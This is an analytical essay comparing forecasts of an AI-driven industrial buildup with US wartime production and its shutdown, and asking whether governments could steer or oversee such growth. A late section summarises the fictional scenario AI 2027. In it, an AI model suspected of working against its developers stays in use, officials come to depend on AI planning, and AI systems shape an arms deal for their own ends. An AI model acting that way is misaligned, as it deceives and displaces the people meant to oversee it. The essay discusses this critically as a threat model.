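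- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so detailed instructions from AI might double output per worker.
- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better organisation might triple output.
- People who lose office jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers.

Multiplying 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. But the first two gains probably overlap, since the best firms are likely to employ many of the best workers. The calculation also leaves out machines and materials. Doubling a factory's workforce doubles its output only if the machines have enough idle hours and the suppliers can keep up. American ammunition output rose far more than tenfold in the war, while steel output only doubled.

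For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year. Its preferred method compares the value of factories with the value they add each year:

doubling time ≈ value of plant ÷ value added per year

Forethought cites the US Bureau of Economic Analysis for $5.4 billion of manufacturing plant and $2.6 billion of value added in 2022. Both figures should be in trillions. GM and Ford alone take in more than $350 billion a year, and the Bureau's data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* put private plant and equipment across the whole US economy at about $27 trillion. The mistake does not change the ratio of plant to annual value added, which is about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6), because both figures are off by the same factor.

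This simple division assumes that new plant produces nothing until the doubling is complete. If new plant began producing immediately, and manufacturers reinvested its output too, the doubling time would be ln 2 ÷ (2.6 ÷ 5.4), or about 1.4 years. Replacing worn-out machines would make it longer. Forethought's estimate of a year or less starts from a two-year doubling and depends on the assumption that AI could make factories two to four times as productive.

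Forethought's other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises this to one to two years, and cheaper AI planning might then halve it. Forethought gives this method less weight and ends its discussion with a vaguer estimate of "a few years".

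Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Under Wright's law, this implies that costs fall by 13 to 50 per cent with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the stock would reach 512 times its original size in 5.25 years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate.

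The wartime record suggests much less acceleration from experience alone. Across a broad range of weapons, each doubling of cumulative output lowered costs by about 4 to 7 per cent, so halving them would take 10 to 17 doublings. AI could make up the difference by speeding up research, but a forecast should treat that speedup as a separate assumption.

For the third stage, Forethought suggests doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but nobody yet knows how to build machines that copy themselves that quickly and also make industrial equipment.

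### Converting car factories to robots

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* estimates how many robots the world's car factories could make if they stopped making cars:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks factories could perhaps reach it in under five years. The 50 per cent is a guess at how much of the factories' capacity, measured by weight, would carry over to robots. Weight is a poor guide, though, because a humanoid has many small motors, gears and sensors for its size, and a factory that presses car doors may not be able to make them. Todd acknowledges that one scarce part, such as a sensor, could limit output.

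If factories could not convert, Todd expects a much slower buildup. Growing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year. Starting from today's 50,000 would shorten that to about 14 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times faster than past industrial growth.

In a reply to Todd, Daniel Kokotajlo based an estimate on American warplane output, which Kokotajlo thought had grown about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. For a human-run buildup of robots, Kokotajlo suggested tenfold growth every year, which would raise output from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years.

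Kokotajlo's extrapolation of robot output goes well beyond the wartime record because it applies the fastest part of the wartime buildup to the whole period. Warplane output rose 105-fold between 1939 and 1944, or about 2.5-fold a year. The same growth would raise robot output from 50,000 a year to about 5 million after five years. Kokotajlo guessed that with superintelligence in charge, output could reach a billion robots a year within about one year.

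In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and the governments waive most regulations. Workers take instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. *AI 2027* says the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with outside trade.

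One of its reference points is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory cannot make another car factory, because it assembles parts and materials from many suppliers, and a second factory would also need machine tools, concrete and electrical equipment that no car plant produces.

The next table shows how quickly robot output would have to double to meet each forecast, starting from 50,000 a year in mid-2026. It also includes Epoch AI's estimate, cited in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, of what component suppliers could support if demand surged.

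| | Growth | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warplanes, 1939–44 | 105-fold | 5 years | 9 months |
| Humanoid robots, past year | 5.3-fold | 1 year | 5 months |
| Epoch AI: 5–15 million a year by 2030 | 100- to 300-fold | 4 years | 6–7 months |
| Todd: 1 billion a year | 20,000-fold | 5 years | 4 months |
| *AI 2027*: 1 million a month by end of 2028 | 240-fold | 2.5 years | 4 months |
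| Kokotajlo, with superintelligence: 1 billion a year | 20,000-fold | 1 year | Under 1 month |

The forecast in *AI 2027* requires robot makers to grow only slightly faster than they did in the past year. However, they are still a tiny industry that buys parts from much larger ones. To keep doubling every four or five months, they would soon need their suppliers to grow quickly too.

### How fast a whole automated economy could grow

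*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes those suppliers. Its calculation uses input-output tables for 402 American industries in 2017 and data on the machines and buildings each industry holds. It assumes that AI and robots can do all the human work, but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017.

Binder looks for the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together if they reinvested everything they made:

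x = Ax + Dx + gKx

As before, x is each industry's output and Ax is the output that industries use up in production. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out machines and buildings. K is the amount of plant needed per unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new plant needed to grow at rate g.

If an economy with a single industry uses up 50 cents of supplies and spends 8 cents replacing worn-out plant for every dollar of output, it has 42 cents left for expansion. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 70 cents of plant, the growth rate g is 0.42 ÷ 0.70, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 14 months.

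For the real economy, Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these results:

| Assumptions | g, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Free labour, plants running around the clock with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| As above, but paying for robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Also allowing for construction delays, costlier mining and cleaner energy | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
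| Also allowing for people to consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference in the central case because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does $5,040 of work a week and pays for itself in about six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two, assuming plants run as they do now, though Binder writes that even this rise would not slow growth significantly.

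The basic result does not seem unique to the United States, since Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gets a somewhat slower rate from a much simpler example. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

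New production methods could raise the rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also discusses removing equipment that exists only for human workers, bringing average factories up to the standard of the best, and using cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. The economy also has few autonomous robots and relatively little capacity to make machine tools.

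A simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how much this matters. Investors put a share s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. After t years its capital is:

K(t) = (sY ÷ g)(eᵍᵗ − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing a dollar of finished output a year takes v dollars of capital, this happens after:

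t = ln(1 + gv ÷ s) ÷ g

In the United States, about 13 per cent of output goes into new buildings and equipment, so this is roughly the most that investors could redirect. With s at 0.13, and round figures of 0.6 for g and 3 for v, the doublings take this long:

| Total output | Years from start | Years for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 times | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 times | 7.6 | 1.4 |
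| 16 times | 8.9 | 1.3 |

The automated sector grows quickly from the start, but at first it is too small to affect the whole economy much. Once it makes up most of the economy, the overall doubling time approaches ln 2 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries separately and keeps consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of plant. With plants running around the clock, utilities take 2.4 years to double and another 1.4 years to double again. If new plant takes half a year to start working and people consume half of all output, the two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years.

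Even these figures are optimistic in some ways, because they assume full automation from the first day and an ideal plan in which every investment goes to the right industry. Wartime planners had far less foresight than that. But industry may already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time AI can run it, which would give the buildup a head start.

In this model, reusing existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, even if they kept almost all their value in their new use. Most factories are in use making things people need, and much of the surplus is in housing, shops and hospitals.

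Converting car factories could still produce a lot of robots quickly, but those robots would need machines to operate, materials to work on and electricity. In Binder's round-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Todd's converted factories would make more than that in one year. A large robot industry could therefore appear well before the rest of the economy had doubled.

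### Which wartime delays AI could shorten

American warplanes rarely took less than three years to go from first idea to combat, and Ford needed four months just for the drawings of its B-24 tooling. AI systems could produce drawings in days and compare thousands of designs in simulation. Engineers would still have to test real machines, because a simulation might miss some faults like those that flight tests revealed in the B-29. Building many prototypes at once would help, but a fault that appears only after six months of use may still take months to find.

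AI could reduce the need for new tooling by designing parts to suit the machines a factory already has. General-purpose robots could also replace some of the special fixtures that made Willow Run so slow to equip and so expensive to change. Factories would still need presses, furnaces and precision machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives delivery times of weeks for standard machinery and over a year for some specialised equipment.

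Builders finished the main assembly building at Willow Run about seven months after breaking ground. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories still take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut that to three to six months.

The saving matters because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. If g₀ is the growth rate without delays and new plant waits L years on average before it starts work, a simplified version of Binder's calculation is:

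g × eᵍᴸ = g₀

Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait between adding them and finishing the project is about half the construction time. With g₀ at 0.8, the economy would double in just over 10 months without any delay. Six-month projects raise the doubling time to about 12 months, and two-year projects raise it to about 17.

AI would probably save the most time on training. Wartime aircraft plants kept losing workers and had to train their replacements. Once one robot has learned a job, engineers can copy its software to every robot of the same type. Until robots can do most of the work, AI could guide inexperienced people step by step, as in *AI 2027*. They would still need practice at skilled work such as welding.

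**Materials.** Poor planning caused many wartime shortages, and AI could prevent much of that by matching deliveries to each factory's needs, but it could not make up for a lack of steel mills. New materials would also take time to mine. Doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have mined so far, about 800 million tonnes, since nearly all of it is still in use. Mining that much again would take 35 years at the present rate.

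Binder replies that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and that mining is only about 1 per cent of total output, so even much costlier ore would hardly slow growth. The argument is convincing about cost but less so about time. The model assumes the same construction delay for every kind of structure, so it would miss the effect of mines that take far longer to open than factories take to build.

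**Power.** Todd assumes that a robot uses 0.3 kilowatts, and Binder about 1 kilowatt. A billion robots running at once would need between 300 and 1,000 gigawatts. That is 22 to 75 per cent of the American generating capacity given in *AI 2027*, not counting power for the factories and data centres. AI could help the grid use existing power stations better, but buyers already wait several years for large turbines and transformers. According to Binder, cheap oil reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing all fossil fuels at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

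The time saved on each step can't simply be added together, because many steps happen at the same time. Wartime engine plants waited about as long for machinery as for the building itself, so halving construction time would not have produced engines much sooner. AI would have to shorten both waits to speed up production much.

### Jobs that robots cannot do

All the fastest forecasts assume that robots can do nearly every job. If a few essential jobs still need people, those jobs eventually limit how fast everything else can grow.

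Binder argues that this leaves a lot of room for growth. If one task in 20 still needs people, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. More generally, if a share h of the work needs people, output can grow by a factor of 1/h, so it can only double if half the work needs people. The argument depends on workers being able to switch tasks easily, but wartime industry ran short of particular skills long before it ran short of workers.

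The economists Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth because of these "weak links", tasks that hold back output when everything around them improves. In their projection, faster automation raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated. Their forecast differs so much from Binder's mainly because they expect people to keep doing important tasks for decades, while Binder asks what would happen if people no longer had to.

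In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that physical work could take far longer to automate than cognitive work, because controlling a body takes much more computation than reasoning does. In Bara's example, computers can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

The example seems to mistake an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity per second, 10²² operations, for its capacity per year. A single server of the kind Binder describes could do nearly 100 times that many operations in a year. If the figure is treated as per second and Bara's other assumptions are unchanged, the physical work becomes automatable after about six years instead of 92. The example covers only about 500,000 workers, so automating all manual work would take longer. Bara's general point could still be right, but the 92-year figure is not good evidence for it.

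### Scarce machines, regulation and demand

Binder expects machine tools to run short at the start of an AI-managed buildup, as they did in 1940, and expects investors to respond by bidding up machinery prices and hiring more people to run underused plants. That would speed up machine production, but toolmakers would need some of the scarce machine tools themselves.

Advanced chips may be an even tighter bottleneck, as readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more chip plants could make up for long construction times. Binder also acknowledged not having studied the problem in detail, and said the model might obscure it by grouping chips with other products. The readers' objection seems strong for the first few years. A shortage of one machine that only a few firms can make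 would barely affect an industry's average but could stop a chip plant from opening.

Regulation, especially building permits, could add further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to weaken such rules, as does Binder, because a country that allowed fast growth would soon outproduce the others. But a country without chip plants or makers of precision machinery would still have to import their products or spend years building its own.

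Growth also depends on demand. American munitions output stopped rising in late 1943 largely because the armed forces did not need more. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy the output of an economy that kept doubling, and the answers included governments in an arms race and owners who want more factories for their own sake. Without such buyers, growth could slow long before industry reached its physical limits, though it would not have to stop. Binder calculates that an economy putting only half its output into expansion would still double every 20 months.

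## Whether states could steer or stop an AI-managed buildup

Stopping a buildup is the hardest test of whether a government can steer it, because by then many people depend on it continuing. The United States ended most of its war production within weeks of Japan's surrender in August 1945, after its officials had argued for almost two years over much smaller cuts.

### How the United States stopped

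By late 1943 munitions output was levelling off and some metals were becoming plentiful. Four aluminium production lines closed that December, the first cut in materials for the war programme, according to *Postlude to War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's history of the war. The War Production Board (WPB) had just decided to let factories make more civilian goods wherever this would not delay more urgent work.

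Nearly everyone agreed that most controls should end once Germany and Japan had both surrendered, but they disagreed about what to do before then. In June 1944 Donald Nelson, the WPB's chairman, announced that manufacturers could build working models of postwar products and order the tools for producing them. Plants with idle workers could also apply to start making civilian goods again. The Army complained to James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, who delayed these applications until 15 August.

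The armed forces pointed out that munitions output had never met its monthly schedule, and it did not do so until March 1945. *Postlude to War* also refers to evidence that the forces' supplies were always adequate. Nelson called the quarrel "a failure to agree on assumptions", according to TIME.

Military leaders asked President Roosevelt to dismiss Nelson. Nelson's deputy, Charles E. Wilson, had also opposed the plan and resigned in August, complaining of attacks that Nelson's staff had inspired, as Dominion's *U.S. War Production* (1944) reported. Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China and put Julius Krug in charge of the WPB.

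Krug kept the plan, but it barely changed what factories made. The War Production Board approved $121 million of civilian production for the last quarter of 1944, and plants made only a fraction of that, while munitions output exceeded $5 billion a month. When Germany held out longer than expected, the armed forces raised their orders again. Officials tightened the rules in December, and the rejection rate in the areas with the worst labour shortages rose from 25 to 58 per cent.

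The armed forces had good reason to resist even small cuts. They would have taken the blame for any shortage at the front, while overproduction mainly hurt other people.

After Japan surrendered, the resistance disappeared. The War Department cancelled 70,848 contracts in August 1945, and employers laid off more than 2.5 million war workers within a month. By the end of August the War Production Board had abolished most priority ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan.

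The sudden end of the war surprised the planners, according to Steinmeyer's *Disposition of Surplus War Property* (1969), but they had already worked out how to end contracts. In early 1944 the government adopted a standard termination clause for many of its supply contracts. A law passed that July provided for quick settlements and for loans to firms awaiting payment. TIME's *Transition Turn on the Heat* describes how the Army even let contractors pretend that it had cancelled their contracts, so that both sides could agree on the terms early.

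By the end of 1945 the government had settled all but 52,000 of the 303,000 contracts it had cancelled during the war. It had much more trouble getting rid of what the factories had already made. It had sold $2.9 billion of surplus property and still held $10 billion, about a third of it aircraft that nobody would buy.

Stopping was possible partly because the government was buying almost half of everything industry made. When it cancelled its orders, many plants had no work left. Companies also wanted their old markets back, and consumers had large savings and years of unmet demand for cars and household appliances. Finally, everyone recognised the surrender as the end of the war. In 1944 each proposed cut had led to an argument about how long the war would last, but by September 1945 soldiers and their families were demanding discharges faster than the Army had planned.

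An AI-managed buildup might have none of these advantages. Private owners could be the main buyers, the buildup itself could be their most profitable market, and rivalry between states has no obvious end date.

### Which wartime powers would survive

**Purchasing.** Cancelling government orders could make an AI-managed buildup go faster. Suppose automated factories would grow at a rate of 0.6 a year if they reinvested everything they made, but the government buys a tenth of their output as weapons. The factories double about every 15 months. If the government cancels its orders and the owners use the spare capacity to build more factories, they double about every 14 months. (Weapons plants would need some time to switch, so the change would not be immediate.)

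If governments were buying most of the output for an arms race, they could still stop the buildup by cancelling their orders. But they would have to be willing to fall behind their rivals. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

The US government financed $16 billion of new plant and equipment during the Second World War, so it could decide much of what was built. Governments would probably have less of this control over an AI-managed buildup, because technology companies already pay for their own data centres, and factories that reinvest their output would need little outside money. Taxation looks more promising. In 1940 Congress sped up construction with tax relief for new munitions plants, and a government could slow construction by taxing new plants heavily, though the owners might then build in another country.

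Advanced chips are probably the nearest modern equivalent to the steel and copper that states rationed in wartime, because so few companies can make them. Electricity is also comparable. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by Benson Pham, data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection. A government that controls permits therefore has some say over who can expand.

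These controls would be strongest early in the buildup. A tank factory soon stops making tanks without new steel, but a data centre can run its existing chips for years without new ones. Binder also expects that a fully automated industrial sector would eventually need nothing from the rest of the economy.

**Legal orders.** The WPB could suspend access to materials for a firm that broke the rules, so its orders were fairly easy to enforce. The Supreme Court upheld a very similar procedure in May 1944.

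*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that the US government already has enough legal power to take control of projects to build AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). It cites export law, secrecy rules and the Defense Production Act, and says a quiet visit from officials might be enough to begin with. But its author claims no legal expertise and relied on two chatbots to check which laws would apply. LawAI, which studies AI law, has called for legislation to replace the use of powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind".

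The government has acted quickly at least once. In 2026 it temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, within days of its release. But restricting access to one product is much simpler than redirecting thousands of factories.

National borders also limit these powers. Binder expects that if one country banned a buildup, the buildup would move to another, where the profits would be enormous. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the necessary robots and AI.

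By 1944 labour was the scarcest input, and officials steered production by controlling access to it. To return to making civilian goods, a plant needed a certificate from the War Manpower Commission that workers were available. Officials could also limit employment at less urgent plants.

The government depended on workers too. Its control over wages rested largely on the unions' promise not to strike. When the promise expired with Japan's surrender, strikes spread, and the National War Labor Board told President Truman that it could no longer deal with them effectively.

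If robots replaced workers, governments could no longer steer the buildup by allocating labor, and workers could no longer resist it by refusing to work. People would keep some influence while factories still needed human labor, as they do early in the buildup in *AI 2027*. After that, only the AI systems or whoever controls them could stop production by withholding labor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

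In 2026, Anthropic gave an early example of an AI supplier refusing a government when it would not let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials wanted those limits removed and threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. It also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

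On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the military free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI 2026).

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in September, in a case that Fortune's *Judge* (2026) had described as separate and narrower. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the decision, which interpreted a supply-chain law broadly, could make contractors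 more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

Even the judge who ruled against the Pentagon accepted that it could stop buying Claude. But that only took a customer away from Anthropic, without giving the military a version of Claude without limits. A firm that turned down war work in 1942 often had little else to make, because the War Production Board had banned so many civilian goods. Anthropic could still sell to private customers, so the instruction to contractors was a much greater threat than losing the Pentagon's own business.

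The Pentagon could drop Claude and still have capable models, because other companies sold them. If one company's AI ran most of the country's missile factories, dropping it would stop missile production, so the government would have to seize the system or accept the company's terms. If several suppliers were equally good, the government could move the factories from one to another, provided the changeover was quick. A government that wants to keep control of an AI-managed buildup therefore has a strong reason to avoid depending on a single supplier.

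In this dispute the government was also using its power to remove limits on AI. A state that was good at steering a buildup might use that ability to get more weapons sooner.

### Whether AI would solve the planners' problem

In 1942 the War Production Board's staff could not keep up with the forms that factories sent in. AI systems could check every plant's stocks and orders continuously and recalculate the needs of every industry whenever a design changed. This would remove much of the delay and confusion that defeated detailed planning.

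Planners also need information that other people have reason to hide. A reader of *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, points out that prices both help to calculate an efficient use of resources and reveal what people want and what they would accept in exchange. The reader expects a superintelligent planner to do the calculation well. It could work out what a chair costs to make without asking a carpenter, but it might struggle to learn how much someone would have to be paid to dig trenches.

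Wartime officials often struggled to get accurate information from companies and agencies. Carmakers said that few of their machine tools could make munitions, and the office that allocated aluminium for aircraft asked for more than it needed. Faster calculation would not have revealed how many tools were usable or how much aluminium was needed. If every company and agency had its own AI system, exaggerated requests might become more convincing.

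The reader allows an exception if a single AI system ran everything, or if many systems shared exactly the same goals, because no part would then gain by misleading another. Planning might work extremely well, but people outside the system could find it very hard to check what they were told.

Better planning would therefore strengthen whoever receives the information and can give the orders. A government that ran the planning system would have far more control than the War Production Board had. If a company ran it, officials would know only what the company chose to share. In 1940 and 1941, officials could compare the carmakers' claims about machine tools with those of toolmakers and the car workers' union. If one company's AI ran an industry, officials would have fewer independent experts to ask.

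### Who would end up in charge

Pham thinks the wartime partnership between government and business is still the right model. The essay proposes a National AGI Consortium, which would coordinate power and computing, pay for research that no single firm would fund, and keep any one company from monopolising federal support. Companies would hold most seats on its board and match the government's money. Congress would have to renew it every five years.

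Pham argues that such bodies can be temporary, noting that the WPB closed in November 1945 and that the semiconductor consortium SEMATECH gave up federal funding in the 1990s. Pham thinks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has lasted since 1958 because the threats it was set up to meet have lasted too. A consortium meant to compete with China could easily last as long.

In the essay, Pham wants the consortium to spread its benefits among states with power projects, districts with defence factories, and universities, so that their representatives will defend it. That would help the consortium survive elections, but it would also give many members of Congress a reason to vote against stopping it.

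The essay also overstates how completely the wartime government took over industry. It claims that about 90 per cent of American manufacturing had converted to war production by 1944, but *Postlude to War* says the government bought almost half of industry's products.

Binder is more worried that ordinary people will lose influence over the state. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Governments with oil income can already ignore their people more easily, and Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate." Voters might keep their legal rights, but a government that could fund and defend itself without them would lose an important practical reason to respect those rights.

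This is a plausible risk, though institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, probably because it was one before it found the oil. The quality of a country's institutions when automation begins may therefore matter a great deal.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant. The Second World War does not show that tighter state control reliably speeds up conversion to war production. An AI-managed buildup could be different because its growth would depend heavily on how much of its output people consumed.

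Binder estimates that an automated economy would double roughly every year if it reinvested everything it made, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Over five years, it would grow 32-fold at the faster rate and eightfold at the slower one. The Soviet Union cut civilian consumption drastically during the war, but its factories still needed workers fed well enough to work. Robots would remove that limit, so a government willing to ignore its people's needs could hold consumption down for much longer.

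In *AI 2027*, officials keep their formal powers but gradually stop using them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using an AI model that researchers suspect of working against them, because China is only two months behind. By 2028 the authorities "almost always accept" the recommendations of the next model, which acts as central planner in the new industrial zones. Its advice on most things is excellent, and they have come to depend on it.

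In this story, the United States and China agree to end their arms buildup in 2029. But the AI systems propose and design the deal for their own purposes, and the factories keep spreading. An agreement to stop making weapons would not necessarily stop the growth of the industry that could make them.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so it cannot show that officials would behave this way, but the wartime record gives a reason to take the idea seriously. Officials were slow to halt civilian car production mainly because halting it would have been expensive and companies resisted. Officials would also have something to lose by objecting to the plans of an AI system that gave excellent advice.

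### Fixing limits in advance

The cancellations of 1945 went smoothly partly because officials had settled the terms beforehand and the surrender made it clear when to apply them. The 1943 policy on civilian goods had no such trigger. Someone had to decide, plant by plant, whether workers were available, and the armed forces could oppose the policy at each stage. A limit on AI would probably be easier to keep if it took effect automatically after an event everyone could see.

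Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit that partly fits this description. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

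A fixed number of days is easy to check, though people could disagree about which models are much stronger. The bigger limitation for controlling a buildup is that the wait applies only to AI research, so factories could keep expanding. The next table shows how much an industry that doubles every year would grow during this wait and several other delays.

| Delay | Length | Industry's growth |
|---|---|---|
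| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 3% |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60–90 days | 12–19% |
| WPB policy on civilian goods, from adoption to the order that put it into effect | 8.5 months | 63% |
| US car production, from the first ordered cut to the last civilian car | 9 months | 68% |
| Preparing the monitoring equipment for Plan A (below) | 1–2 years | 100–300% |

Amodei's proposed wait would have few drawbacks and would give people time to test a model before it designed its successor. It could slow an AI-managed buildup indirectly, by delaying better robot designs and planning. A similar wait before any new model could run factories would affect the buildup more directly.

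Strict AI regulation faces political opposition. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, in July 2026. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any strict law would also have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

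Companies could agree on limits without waiting for Congress. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September asks AI developers to negotiate a shared framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify. The developers have the same problem as the carmakers of 1941, none of whom would stop making cars until the WPB ordered them all to. A voluntary agreement would have to assure each company that the others were complying.

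The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a much more ambitious proposal called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to it, explains how it would work:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace nearly all the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which each side can inspect.
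3. They set a ceiling on how capable AI models may be, and raise it at the same time in both countries.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause for several years at about the level of the most brilliant people, while AI systems work on making more powerful ones safe.
5. They confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

In *AI 2027* the special zones free AI-run industry from most regulations, while in Plan A they keep it where other countries can watch it. The fifth step addresses the risk that different growth rates could restart the arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

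Plan A deals with several of the problems that made wartime cuts hard. Neither country would have to fall behind by stopping first, and both would have an agreed ceiling before anyone had won or lost. Chips are also sensible to control because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones.

The plan assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, so it shows what a wise government might do but gives little indication of how likely that is. Its portrayal of China is meant to be realistic. The paper estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Both estimates would have to be roughly right for the deal to be safe.

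The deal would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish the dangerous part of AI development by about 2040, while the deal still holds.

Plan A limits how capable AI models can be and where they can build, but it predicts that the economy will still grow by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages each year. An automated industry that doubled every year for ten years would be about 1,000 times its original size. If the agreement then collapsed, both countries could start converting factories on that scale to weapons production.

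## Whether people could oversee an AI-managed buildup

Any limit on a buildup, including the ones in Plan A, works only if somebody finds out in time when a factory or a country breaks it. American officials in the Second World War were better at counting what factories made than at judging whether those products worked. Almost nobody in Congress knew what the largest secret project was for.

### What wartime officials could count

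The Army Air Forces (AAF) tracked finished planes most closely. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the AAF's wartime statistics, every unit in the United States that held planes reported daily by teletype. Each report gave the number of planes of each model, how many were out of service, and the serial number of every plane gained or lost. Overseas commands cabled their losses and often had to correct those reports in monthly airmail summaries. Spare parts and supplies came to more than 600,000 separate items, so officials in the United States listed them monthly, with different classes on different days.

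Officials had monthly counts of each type of new plane, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that the War Production Board (WPB) published its munitions index with a lag. Firms had to supply much of the information that the controls relied on. At the start of 1944, WPB orders required industry to file 186,875 applications and reports a month. The WPB reported that by mid-June it had eliminated almost two-fifths of them to reduce the burden.

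Even an accurate count of output could mislead. In 1942 the Navy accepted 50 light bombers from Curtiss-Wright's new plant in Columbus, Ohio. These were presumably Helldivers, the dive-bombers the Navy had paid the company to make there. But in July 1943 a Senate committee found that the company had still not made a single Helldiver the Navy considered usable in combat, according to Time's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943).

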